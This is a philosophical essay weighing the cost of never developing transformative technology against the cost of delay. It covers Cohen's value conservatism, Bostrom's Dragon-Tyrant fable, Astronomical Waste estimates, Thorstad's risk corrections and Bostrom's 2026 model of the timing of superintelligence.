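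Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate this with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo could have destroyed the statue and used its material to carve an even more beautiful *Eve*. Someone who cared only about the total beauty would tell him to go ahead. On Cohen's view, that person would be treating *David* as a mere container for beauty. Cohen applied the same idea to human nature, writing that he would not want genetic engineers to remove all of humanity's bad features. He suggested that even these help make human beings the particular creatures that people cherish. He added that people have a further reason to preserve human beings, which is that "they are us".

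If Cohen was right that people can have good reason to prefer something because it already exists, calling that preference a bias begs the question. The poisoned water example is harder for him, because people who let the chemical disappear are allowing a long-standing human trait to change. He could appeal to another conservative idea he discussed, that people should accept some things as given instead of trying to control them. That idea might permit the natural recovery but rule out deliberate enhancement. But he would then be objecting to how people became more intelligent, and they might still be better off with the higher intelligence.

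Pugh and colleagues reply partly with Cohen's own concessions. He accepted that a large enough gain can justify replacing something valuable, though people should regret the loss, and he thought justice always overrides the conservative bias. Since transhumanists believe the gain would be enormous, they could accept his principle and still favour enhancement. Cohen also wanted All Souls College in Oxford to keep its character, but not to stay exactly the same. The college has added plumbing and electricity over the centuries without losing that character, whereas a glass tower in the main quad would spoil it. Similarly, average IQ scores have risen over recent generations, and few people think this has damaged human nature.

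Pugh and colleagues also argue that life extension conserves existing value. They imagine Edward, whose father died at seventy-two regretting all he had not done. Edward takes drugs that stop him ageing and give him thirty more years. Ageing would have destroyed his hearing, memory and strength. Someone who wants to preserve valuable things has as much reason to protect these as to repair the stonework of an old college.

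Other philosophers doubt that existence itself explains Cohen's examples. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that an object's historical significance can be part of its value, so a supposedly better replacement may not be better. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, observes that nobody needs to preserve a sandcastle for ever or prolong a pleasant sensation when a slightly better one could take its place. He proposes that people have reason to preserve things worth caring about for their own sake, when and because survival is good for those things. This view would favour keeping existing people alive and well, but it wouldn't obviously favour keeping their abilities fixed.

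Cohen's argument is therefore strongest against replacing humanity with something that has no connection to it. Bostrom had also rejected replacement, arguing that people are not disposable. *Bioconservatism, partiality, and the human nature objection to enhancement* suggests that opponents could go further by combining Cohen's view with reasonable partiality towards humanity. This would give them a principled reason to accept some loss of value to remain human, but they would still have to say how much loss they would accept.

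### The dragon

*The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant* (Bostrom, 2002) addresses premise 3 through a story in which a dragon stands for ageing. The dragon demands ten thousand people a day to eat, and later a hundred thousand. People always send the old, who have at least had a few decades of life. After centuries of failing to kill the dragon, they stop trying. The king builds a railway to deliver the victims on time, and his moral adviser says it is a blessing that life is finite. When engineers propose a missile, the adviser objects that killing the dragon would undermine human dignity. A small boy says that the dragon is bad and that he wants his granny back. The missile takes twelve years to build. After it kills the dragon, the king says that millions of people need not have died and asks why they started so late.

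The dragon in Bostrom's "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" represents ageing. Bostrom argues that people can grow so used to an evil that they stop recognising it as one, even though it is still an evil and each day of delay in ending it has victims. Readers don't have to decide whether missing a good is as bad as suffering a harm, because Bostrom presents the missing good as protection from a harm that is already happening.

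"The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" compares ageing to a dragon that eats people. The comparison is persuasive for disease and frailty, which most people already consider bad. It is less helpful for posthuman music or emotions that nobody has yet felt, because people don't fall ill or die for lack of them. The fable also gives little space to the view that a person can have lived a complete life. The only character who defends this view at length is a pompous official. Bostrom took the official's phrases mostly verbatim from contemporary writers, and cites the bioethicist Leon Kass as an example. Someone who thinks death at ninety can be a fitting end, and not just an unavoidable one, would reject the comparison.

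Bostrom called the search for a cure for ageing an urgent moral imperative, but the king in his story is still cautious. A week before the planned launch, the chief scientist reports that the missile is ready. Launching early would save 700,000 people, but a failure would set the project back by about four years. The king tells her to check everything again. At a hundred thousand deaths a day, a four-year delay would mean about 146 million deaths, so the extra week is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of failure by roughly half a percentage point. The king doesn't regret the final checks, though he does regret the years when nobody was working on the missile.

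### Who loses when nobody is deprived

The people the dragon eats exist, so it is clear who suffers the loss. It is less clear when posthumans never come into being. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) called the good lives that a delay prevents an opportunity cost, an economist's term for the value of an alternative that someone gives up. A man who keeps his savings under the floorboards for thirty years loses the interest he could have earned, even though he still has all the money he put there. Unlike posthumans who never exist, though, he is there to miss what he lost.

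On the impersonal view, the loss is the difference in value between a world with many wonderful lives and a world without them. People who hold the person-affecting view ask whom the loss is worse for. Nebel describes a common reason for thinking that it is worse for no one. If a woman had never existed, there would have been no "her" for whom that was worse, so coming into existence can't have been better for her than the alternative. Bostrom wrote that on the person-affecting view, even extinction would be bad only because of what it did to past or existing lives.

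Future generations raise a further problem, which Bostrom mentioned in a footnote. Any policy with large effects on the future will change who meets whom and when they conceive, and therefore who is born. If governments banned life extension today, most of the people alive in 2200 would never have been born without the ban, so they could not complain that it made them worse off. This seems to imply that a permanent ban harms only people alive when it begins.

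However, a ban lasts only as long as people keep it in force. People alive in 2200 might live much longer if their governments repealed it and resumed the research, so they could lose those extra years if their governments refused. On the person-affecting view, never developing the technology could therefore impose a new loss on each generation. That view would still not count the additional people who might have lived in a larger posthuman civilisation.

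Many philosophers also accept an asymmetry about creating people. They think people have a duty not to create someone whose life would be miserable, but no duty to create someone just because that person would be happy. On this view, a couple who decide not to have children do not wrong the happy child they might have had, but they would have a strong reason not to conceive if they knew their child would suffer terribly throughout a short life. Jan Narveson defended a version of this view in 1967.

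Neither view easily accounts for both halves of the asymmetry. On the impersonal view, the child's suffering is a reason not to create it, but another child's happiness is equally a reason to create that one. On the simplest person-affecting view, existing can't be better for someone than never existing, but then it apparently can't be worse either, so the miserable child has no complaint. Defenders of the asymmetry often reply that the miserable child, once born, is a real person who suffers, whereas no one misses out if the happy child is never born.

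| View | People alive now die when technology could have saved them | Happy posthumans never exist | Miserable posthumans come into existence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonal | A loss | A loss | Bad |
| Simple person-affecting | A loss | No loss | Not worse for those posthumans |
| Asymmetry | A loss | No loss that anyone has a duty to prevent | Bad |

If miserable lives give a reason against creating people but happy lives give no reason to create them, building a posthuman society looks much less attractive. Suppose it would contain ninety-nine new people whose lives are worth +50 on some scale and one whose life is worth −50. Adding up the value impersonally gives 99 × 50 − 50 = 4,900. Under the asymmetry, only the −50 counts, so it would be better not to build that society. By the same reasoning, ordinary people should stop having children, since some of those children will be miserable.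 A defender of the asymmetry can avoid this by letting happy lives offset miserable ones without providing a reason of their own to create anyone. People would then be free to build the posthuman society but would have no duty to build it for the sake of those who would live there.

Permanent non-development also differs from extinction because humanity survives. *Why Prevent Human Extinction?* argues against the view that extinction would be bad partly because humanity has value in itself, apart from the welfare of future people. If that view is right, permanent non-development would at least preserve that value. The two tragedies in the Transhumanist Declaration are therefore closest to equal for someone who cares only about the number and quality of good lives.

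### What people say about losing a utopia

Psychologists have tested how ordinary people think about a lost future. The philosopher Derek Parfit had asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because only extinction would eliminate the whole future.

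Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted this comparison, replacing 99 per cent with 80 per cent to make recovery more plausible. They asked participants to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The study counted those who chose the latter as finding extinction uniquely bad.

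Schubert and colleagues surveyed a British sample of 1,251 people, an American sample of 855 and a sample of 196 Oxford students, and randomly assigned each participant to one version of the question. In one version, zebras replaced humans, and in another the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In the utopia version, survivors of the 80 per cent catastrophe eventually recovered, and humanity then enjoyed a very long future without war, crime or depression. Each student saw either the control version or the utopia version.

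| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

*Share of participants with the expected ranking who found extinction uniquely bad.*

Few members of the public found extinction uniquely bad without prompting, but most did when it meant losing a utopia. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people usually focus on the immediate deaths and neglect what would have come later. More people found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras, which supports this conclusion, since people probably feel less for zebras as victims. The evidence from sterilisation is less consistent because the effect fell just short of statistical significance in the American sample. Schubert and colleagues also recruited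 71 people who considered reducing existential risk their most important cause. Of those who gave the expected ranking, 86 per cent found extinction uniquely bad in the control version and 95 per cent in the utopia version, so learning that the future would be good made little difference to them.

The percentages leave out people who gave a different ranking. When everyone in the two British groups is included, the share who found extinction uniquely bad still rises from 19 per cent in the control version to 67 per cent in the utopia version.

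It is harder to tell how much of the rise was due to the quality of the future. In the long-term reminder, participants read only that humanity *could* recover and have a long future, whereas in the utopia version they read that it *would*, and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture for ever. They may have been responding to the certainty of recovery or the loss of culture as well as to the promised happiness. The wording also drew their attention to everything that extinction would take away, which may have suggested the answer.

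The results count against the idea that ordinary people consider only those already alive, but a survey can't establish that people are right to care about a lost future. Participants also never compared a utopia with permanent non-development, in which humanity survives indefinitely in roughly its present condition. The utopia they read about contained no posthumans, only people much like themselves who were happier and no longer fought wars.

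In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) repeated the question of whether extinction would be bad, but not the comparison with utopia. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, between 66 and 70 per cent of participants said that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, compared with 78 per cent of Americans in the earlier research. Between 21 and 27 per cent said it would be neither good nor bad. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die.

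How highly people prioritised reducing the risk of extinction depended heavily on how they were asked. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction on its own, 63 per cent of one American sample agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When another American sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

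## The size of the loss over the whole future

If a good that never arrives can count as a loss, the size of the loss depends on how much good the future could have held. On the impersonal view, that means counting everyone who might ever live. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom tried to estimate this total by asking how many worthwhile lives an advanced civilisation could support with the energy from stars that now goes unused.

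### Counting the lives

Bostrom confined himself to the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies to which the Milky Way belongs, and to machinery that someone had at least outlined on paper. His main estimate assumes that computers could run human minds:

1. The supercluster contains about 10<sup>13</sup> stars, or ten trillion.
2. A planet-sized computer drawing on a single star could perform about 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second. Computers around all the stars could therefore perform 10<sup>13</sup> × 10<sup>42</sup> = 10<sup>55</sup>.
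3. A human brain performs roughly 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, or fewer. Dividing 10<sup>55</sup> by 10<sup>17</sup> gives room for 10<sup>38</sup> simulated people at once.
4. If each of them lives for a century, a century of delay costs 10<sup>38</sup> lives. A century lasts about 3.2 × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so each second costs about 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> lives, which Bostrom rounded up to 10<sup>29</sup>.

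Anyone who doubts that a simulated mind would be conscious will doubt that these lives have any value. Bostrom therefore made a second estimate that counts only biological people. If ten billion of them could live around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10<sup>23</sup>, and each second of delay would mean the loss of more than 10<sup>13</sup> lives, over a thousand times the present population of the Earth.

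These figures are not predictions. Bostrom gave no argument for ten billion people per star, and he thought the exact numbers mattered less than the fact that they were huge. He rejected a larger estimate, of 10<sup>46</sup> lives a century, because it assumed that a civilisation could make productive use of all the energy now going to waste, which no known technology comes close to doing. He also left out most of the universe that people might reach, because the larger the region, the greater the chance that an alien civilisation would get there first.

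Bostrom assumed that the people would have lives worth living, that one person's welfare counts no less because many others are happy, and that welfare counts equally whenever it occurs. A person does not have to be a utilitarian to accept these assumptions, since the good in those lives could be friendship, noble character or beauty as well as pleasure. Bostrom thought the conclusion would survive some discounting of the future, but a constant discount rate would have to be extremely low. Crossing the supercluster would take tens of millions of years even near the speed of light. At a discount rate of a thousandth of one per cent a year, a life fifty million years from now counts for about 10<sup>−217</sup> of a life today, and even 10<sup>38</sup> lives a century would count for practically nothing.

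### Why Bostrom put safety before speed

Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should care far more about safety than about speed, even though, by these figures, bringing colonisation forward by a single second would add more lives than every charity in history has saved. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people could change the date of colonisation only by years or decades. A disaster that prevented colonisation altogether would lose all of those billions of years.

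A little algebra gives the exchange rate between the two. Suppose that the resources stay usable for T years, that each of those years is equally valuable, and that civilisation has a probability p of surviving to use them. A delay of d years that raises the probability by Δp breaks even when

(p + Δp) × (T − d) = p × T

which gives d = T × Δp ÷ (p + Δp). Take T as one billion years and Δp as one percentage point, or 0.01. Because p + Δp can't exceed 1, d is at least 10 million years. If p starts at 50 per cent, d is nearly 20 million. Bostrom stated the result without the algebra: one percentage point less existential risk would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. By the same formula, a ten-year halt would pay for itself if it raised the chance of survival by one part in a hundred million.

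Nick Bostrom called reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians. He thought that in practice they could simplify the instruction to maximise expected utility to "Minimize existential risk!"

The loss from delay is small only in comparison with the value of safety. By Bostrom's larger estimate, a ten-year halt would forfeit 10<sup>37</sup> lives, so a halt that made nobody safer would be a terrible waste on the impersonal view. But a permanent halt would be far worse. On the smaller, biological estimate, 10<sup>23</sup> people a century for a billion years comes to 10<sup>30</sup> lives. If humanity stayed on Earth for that time with a population of one billion, the total would be 10<sup>16</sup>.

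| Outcome | Share of a billion-year future lost |
|---|---|
| Ten-year halt | One part in 100 million |
| Thousand-year halt | One part in a million |
| Ten-million-year halt | One per cent |
| Permanent non-development | All but one part in 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Extinction now | All |

*The table assumes that humanity survives each halt and that value rises in proportion to the number of lives.*

On these assumptions, never developing the technology and going extinct are almost equally bad, and even a thousand-year halt does almost no harm. The most important thing about a halt is therefore whether it ends. People alive today would die long before a thousand-year halt ended, so they have reason to judge it differently.

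### How never building came to be classed with extinction

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) had already counted permanent non-development among the worst things that could happen. He divided existential disasters into four types. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a "crunch", human life continues but humanity can never become posthuman. In a "shriek", some kind of posthuman world arises, but it contains only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually loses almost everything that people value.

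Bostrom suggested several causes of a crunch. Civilisation might collapse after using up the coal, oil and minerals that a simpler society would need to rebuild it. A fundamentalist religious or ecological movement might come to control a world government and stop technological progress, using advanced surveillance or mind control to prevent revolts. Progress might also stall without a world government, as it has for long periods in many parts of the world. Or the technical obstacles to becoming posthuman might be too great, which he called "technological arrest". He also considered genetic decline, but thought it far too slow to matter.

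People deliberately forgo the technology only in the world government scenario. Opposing bans could not prevent technological arrest, because in that scenario the technology was never within reach.

In 2002, Bostrom thought a crunch much less likely than a bang. He advised readers to keep crunches in mind without letting them dominate their thinking, and to reconsider if technological and economic development slowed substantially. He also thought it misguided to put the overall probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent. His ranking of the dangers therefore gave little support to people who worried mainly about excessive caution.

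He also argued that if failing to develop an advanced civilisation is itself an existential disaster, humanity has no chance of avoiding existential disaster without technology. With technology it has some chance, even though technology creates the greatest dangers. His rule of thumb, "maxipok", was to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning one that avoids existential disaster. Suppose that building a technology now has a 70 per cent chance of an acceptable outcome, and that building it after fifty years of preparation has an 80 per cent chance. Under maxipok, waiting fifty years is better than building now, and both are better than never building, which by definition has no chance of an acceptable outcome.

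Bostrom counted permanent non-development as a disaster because he thought most of the value in humanity's future depended on becoming posthuman. Defining it as a disaster doesn't show that it is bad, so someone who rejects premise 1 or the impersonal view can reject the classification too.

In 2013, Bostrom replaced the category "crunches" with "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which he defined as a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. Civilisation could stagnate by collapsing and never recovering, by collapsing repeatedly, or by levelling off. A permanent ban on transformative technology would count as levelling off, even if people under it were comfortable.

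In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risk, Toby Ord used different categories. Humanity could lose its potential through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. Ord divided dystopias into those that nobody wants, those that a few people impose on the rest, and those that most people want. A world that had permanently renounced new technology would fit the second type if a regime enforced the ban, and the third if most people were content with it.

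A classical utilitarian might classify a society as an existential catastrophe even if everyone in it lived as well as the most privileged citizens of rich countries do today, because it would contain so little of the happiness that could have existed. "Catastrophe" here describes how far the society falls short of the best possible future, and doesn't imply that life in it is bad. Most people would call such a society a triumph, and it seems strange to call a contented society a dystopia.

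### What a year of delay costs

Bostrom's exchange rate relied on a round figure of a billion years. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, used the expansion of the universe instead. Distant galaxies are receding so fast that a spacecraft leaving Earth could never catch up with most of them, and each year a few more pass out of reach. Ord called the region that people can still influence the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, about a twentieth of those now visible from Earth.

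Ord calculated that each year of delay reduces what humanity could reach by only about one part in five billion, or roughly four galaxies out of 20 billion. He argued that the proportion matters rather than the number of galaxies, so losing whole galaxies is a weaker reason for haste than it might seem. At that rate, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth about 50 million years of delay, even more than Bostrom had estimated.

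The AI researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion in 2014 without considering galaxies. He was responding to the argument that because progress has made life better so far, speeding it up must be very valuable. Christiano accepted this for people living over the next hundred years, and perhaps the next five hundred. But he argued that material progress must reach a ceiling long before human society ends. An economy that grew by 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years would become about 10<sup>86</sup> times larger, which is far more than the number of atoms in the galaxy. Once society is near the ceiling, it makes little difference whether it arrived a century earlier. Turning the world of 1800 into the world of 1900 overnight would have made life much better for people in the nineteenth century, but the events after 1900 would then have happened the same way, a hundred years sooner.

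Christiano assumed that progress would eventually reach the ceiling, so his argument counts against hurrying but gives no reason to accept a ban that keeps society permanently below it.

One reader objected that the timing of some dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, does not depend on human progress, so a society that advances faster will be better prepared for them. Christiano put the combined risk from natural disasters and hostile aliens below 0.01 per cent a year. The reader answered that this could still mean a 10 per cent risk over a thousand years. That is correct, but advancing progress by one year removes only one year of exposure, and so reduces the risk by at most 0.01 percentage points.

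This is still far more than the value of the lost time, because a reduction of 0.01 percentage points is 500,000 times as large as one part in five billion. On the impersonal view, the worst thing about waiting is therefore that something might destroy civilisation in the meantime. How serious this is depends on whether the threat would continue during a halt. The risk of an asteroid strike would remain, but people could not release an engineered virus if nobody had learned to make one.

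Ord developed this distinction in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), published by a research organisation. Suppose that life improves from one period to the next, with quality scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and that humanity then comes to an end. The total is 15. Now suppose that people skip the first period and move straight to the second:

- **If an outside event fixes the end date**, such as the death of the Sun, people gain an extra period at the highest level. The scores are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5, and the total rises to 19.
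- **If progress itself brings about the end**, for instance through the invention of a weapon that destroys everyone, the end also comes one period earlier. The scores are 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the total falls to 14.

In the second case, people reach the best period sooner but lose one of the earlier ones without gaining anything in return. Ord did not claim that this case was more likely. He argued that nobody can know whether speeding up all progress is good without considering what will eventually end humanity, which historians and economists rarely discuss. He also pointed out that the argument compares faster with slower progress. It doesn't undermine the claim that progress is better than stasis, which is the claim that matters for permanent non-development.

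### Thorstad's objections to the arithmetic

The calculations so far mostly assume that a civilisation that survives its present dangers will last for a very long time. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argued that this assumption greatly inflates the value of reducing risk. He accepted for the sake of argument that more happy people make the world better, and objected only to others' calculations.

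Thorstad's first complaint was about Bostrom's 2013 claim that, if Earth can support 10<sup>16</sup> more lives over the next billion years, reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 10<sup>8</sup> lives. That reduction applies to the risk of a disaster at any time in the next ten million centuries. To have even one chance in 10<sup>8</sup> of lasting that long, humanity would have to keep the risk in every century below about two in a million. Many people who worry about extinction put the risk in this century at 15 to 20 per cent. Thorstad added that people alive now may be able to make this century safer, but probably have little influence over the risk a million centuries from now.

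He also argued that many estimates ignore background risk. Saving humanity from one disaster is worth less if another is likely to follow. If the risk of extinction is r in every century, the chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)<sup>i</sup>. Adding up those chances over a very long future gives an expected (1 − r) ÷ r further centuries. That is only four centuries when r is 20 per cent, and ninety-nine when r is 1 per cent. Thorstad recalculated several estimates of the number of future lives:

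| Future | If humanity lasts the full period | 20% risk per century | 1% risk | 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, 1 billion people, 1 billion years | 10<sup>16</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 10<sup>11</sup> | 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Earth, 10 billion people, 1 million years | 10<sup>14</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>12</sup> | 10<sup>13</sup> |
| The whole Milky Way, 10 trillion years | 10<sup>36</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>28</sup> |

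Assumptions about future risk can change practical conclusions. In one model by other researchers, spending $250 billion to reduce biological risks by 1 per cent costs between $31 and $1,600 for each year of life saved. Thorstad put the cost at $12,500 to $625,000, assuming a total extinction risk of 20 per cent per century. If the spending made only the present century safer, the cost rose to between $60,000 and $3.1 million. The best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

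Thorstad modelled only extinction, and left out catastrophes in which humanity survives without fulfilling its potential. In his table, a constant risk shrinks an Earthbound future and a galactic one in the same proportion, so at every level of risk shown, a full Milky Way contains about 10<sup>15</sup> times as many lives as an Earth with ten billion people. If permanent non-development kept humanity on Earth, it would therefore still forfeit nearly all possible future lives, although the risk makes their number much smaller.

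His correction is a bigger problem for the claim that delay loses almost nothing. If the risk to civilisation stays at 20 per cent per century whether or not anyone builds the technology, each year of waiting reduces the expected value of the future by about 0.22 per cent. If success is otherwise likely, making the technology one percentage point safer would then justify a delay of about four and a half years, compared with Bostrom's 10 million. At a risk of 1 per cent per century, it would justify about a hundred years. Bostrom's rate is correct only if almost nothing threatens civilisation while it waits, or if the danger comes from new technology and a halt would postpone it too.

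### Fewer people, and a reply

Thorstad's remaining objection was that estimates like Bostrom's count how many people the universe could hold, which may have little to do with how many will exist. Birth rates have fallen below the replacement level of about two children per woman in most rich countries, and population growth will probably stop before 2100. If the worldwide average settles at 1.66, one projection implies that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Even an average of 1.8 gives only about 30 billion. Thorstad thought easier childcare and fertility treatment were unlikely to reverse the trend, because birth rates have fallen even as both improved a great deal.

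He also examined a much more optimistic model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, in which humanity spreads in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. In that model, spending a million dollars on preventing extinction does more good than spending it on global health if the annual risk of extinction is below 0.0135 per cent. Thorstad thought settlers would be slow to move on while they still had plenty of room. If they spend a thousand years filling each planet before travelling five light-years to the next, the threshold falls almost tenfold, to 0.00145 per cent.

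Population trends are weaker evidence about the future that transhumanists had in mind. If people stopped ageing, a birth rate of 1.66 would still limit how many were ever born, but not how long they lived. Computers could also copy simulated minds without anyone deciding to raise a child. Thorstad set digital minds aside, partly because it is unclear whether they are possible or would have value, and partly because their numbers might follow different rules. His objection is therefore strongest against Bostrom's estimate of 10<sup>23</sup> biological people, which Bostrom offered as the more cautious of his two estimates.

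*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, an online reply, accepts that Thorstad's corrections reduce the value of preventing extinction, but argues that they reduce it too little to matter. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that humanity could reach a state with almost no risk of extinction, perhaps with the help of advanced AI. Suppose also that after surviving one threat, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving all the others until it gets there. Preventing extinction is then a hundred times less valuable than if a safe future were guaranteed. But if there is even a one in ten thousand chance that the future could hold 10<sup>52</sup> happy people, the expected number is 10<sup>48</sup>, and dividing that by a hundred still leaves an enormous 10<sup>46</sup>. The reply argues similarly that if birth rates fall but there is a 1 per cent chance that people will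 fill the universe anyway, the estimate drops by only another factor of a hundred.

The reply is right that a small chance of an extremely long future can outweigh a large chance of a short one. Thorstad's assumption that risk stays constant is also a strong one. One reader of the reply suggested that a civilisation spread over several star systems would be very hard to destroy. If ten settlements each had an independent 20 per cent chance of dying out in a century, the chance of losing all ten would be 0.2<sup>10</sup>, or about one in ten million. But a war or a hostile AI might spread from one settlement to the others, so the risks might not be independent.

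Another reader objected that the case for preventing extinction now requires several extra assumptions, including that some powerful technology will eliminate all the other dangers. People who found the original argument attractive might not accept them. A more general worry is that someone could defend almost any conclusion by multiplying a tiny probability by a large enough imagined future population. Nobody can reliably distinguish a chance of one in ten thousand from one in a trillion in predictions about the next billion years.

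Even if the reply succeeds, it doesn't restore Bostrom's exchange rate for delay. If reaching a safe state depends on the technology, waiting leaves humanity exposed to other dangers, and a larger future makes an early disaster worse. Someone who accepts the reply and thinks existing weapons pose a high risk would have an impersonal reason to hurry, while someone who thinks most of the danger comes from the technology itself would have a reason to wait.

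### Whether the loss keeps growing with the numbers

In Bostrom's sums, a future with twice as many good lives is twice as valuable. The sums also led him to concentrate on whether humanity avoids existential disaster, and much less on how well it does afterwards. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), also published by Forethought, challenges that priority with an example in which terrorists' weapons create a 1 per cent risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would eliminate the risk, but it would also permanently reduce cultural diversity and freedom, making the future 5 per cent less valuable at every later time. If surviving without the government is worth 100, the expected value is 0.99 × 100 = 99 without it and 95 with it. Following maxipok would mean choosing the government because it lowers existential risk, even though the expected value is lower.

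Bostrom said the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures are either very good or very bad. If many futures lie in between, a delay could be worthwhile even when it does nothing to prevent extinction. On Bostrom's figure of a billion years, a permanent improvement of 1 per cent in the quality of the future would be worth about 10 million years of waiting, provided civilisation survived the wait. People might achieve such an improvement by sharing power more widely, or by taking more time to consider what they value before making choices that later generations can't reverse. A delay that let a dictator take control would make the future worse.

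There may also be a limit to how valuable any future can be. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely, with little suffering and a thriving natural world. Few people would give up a guarantee of this for a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. Yet the gamble can be far better if judged by the expected number of lives. Over a billion years, the utopia would contain 10<sup>18</sup> lives, while a supercluster full of biological people would contain 10<sup>30</sup>. A 0.1 per cent chance of 10<sup>30</sup> lives gives an expected 10<sup>27</sup>, a billion times more than the utopia.

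Someone who refuses the gamble may think that each additional good life adds less value than the last, and that total value approaches an upper limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers this view as a possible defence of maxipok, since most futures in which humanity survives might then come close to the limit, but doesn't find it adequate. The view would also shrink the loss from never building, because humanity could achieve most of the possible value without filling other galaxies. Technology would still matter if people needed it to end disease and suffering, since the common-sense utopia includes continuing scientific and technological progress. But the loss would then depend mainly on how much better those people's lives could have been, rather than on the factor of 10<sup>14</sup> between Earth's population and the supercluster's.

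## What waiting costs people alive today

On the impersonal view, a ten-year halt loses only about one part in a hundred million of the future, because the stars will last for billions of years. A halt matters more on the person-affecting view, because people alive today have about forty years left on average, and those who die during the halt won't benefit from whatever comes after it. Bostrom saw early on that the person-affecting view gives speed much more weight, and in 2026 he tried to work out how much.

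### Speed in Bostrom's early work

In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom remarked that a transition to a posthuman world could count as an existential disaster if it came after almost everyone now alive had died. A century's delay would barely reduce humanity's potential, so the remark fits his definition of an existential disaster only if the interests of people alive today count separately from humanity's prospects.

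Bostrom developed the idea in section IV of "Astronomical Waste", after telling utilitarians to put safety first. He asked how someone should act if they care only about people who exist or will exist anyway. In the first case he considered, nobody alive today lives to see space settled, and extinction would cut about forty years from each of six billion lives. He thought this would be a terrible disaster but comparable in scale to poverty, hunger and disease, so reducing existential risk would be very important without overriding everything else.

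He then argued that some people alive today might live that long. Because technology forecasts have such a poor record, he thought nobody could justify putting the chance below about 1 per cent. He was less sure how much vast resources would benefit a person, since Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than people with far less money. But if resources could buy longer life and greater mental powers, their value might not level off in the same way. Someone with person-affecting views would then want both to prevent extinction and to keep existing people alive until the benefits arrive. When speed and safety conflict, they would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a global catastrophe.

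In "Transhumanist Values", an essay calling for wide access to enhancement, Bostrom wrote that about 150,000 people were dying every day without having had the chance to become posthuman. By 2026 he was using a figure of 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. This is an upper limit on the deaths that a day's delay would allow, because it includes every cause of death and the technology might not prevent them all.

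With just over eight billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to about 82 million expected deaths, or roughly sixteen months of deaths at the present rate. Counting only people alive today, and assuming survivors could all expect the same long life, making the technology one percentage point safer would therefore justify waiting about sixteen months. On the impersonal view, Bostrom estimated that the same improvement would justify waiting more than ten million years.

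### Launching now or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considered the choice from the point of view of people alive today. He was responding partly to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone and that governments should ban its development. Bostrom replied that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since everyone now alive will die within decades anyway.

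Bostrom compared humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. The patient may die during the operation, but without it the disease will eventually kill them. Bostrom thought other writers' comparison to Russian roulette was misleading, because a person who declines to play is safe.

His first model allows only two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. It needs two estimates of how long people will live:

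- **Without superintelligence**, people have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom subtracted the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounded the result.
- **With superintelligence**, they have about 1,400 years. He assumed that new medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, and 1 ÷ 0.0007 is roughly 1,400.

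If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below about 97 per cent. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would be 98.6 per cent. With a more modest gain, from 40 years to 60, it would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if those years were also twice as good.

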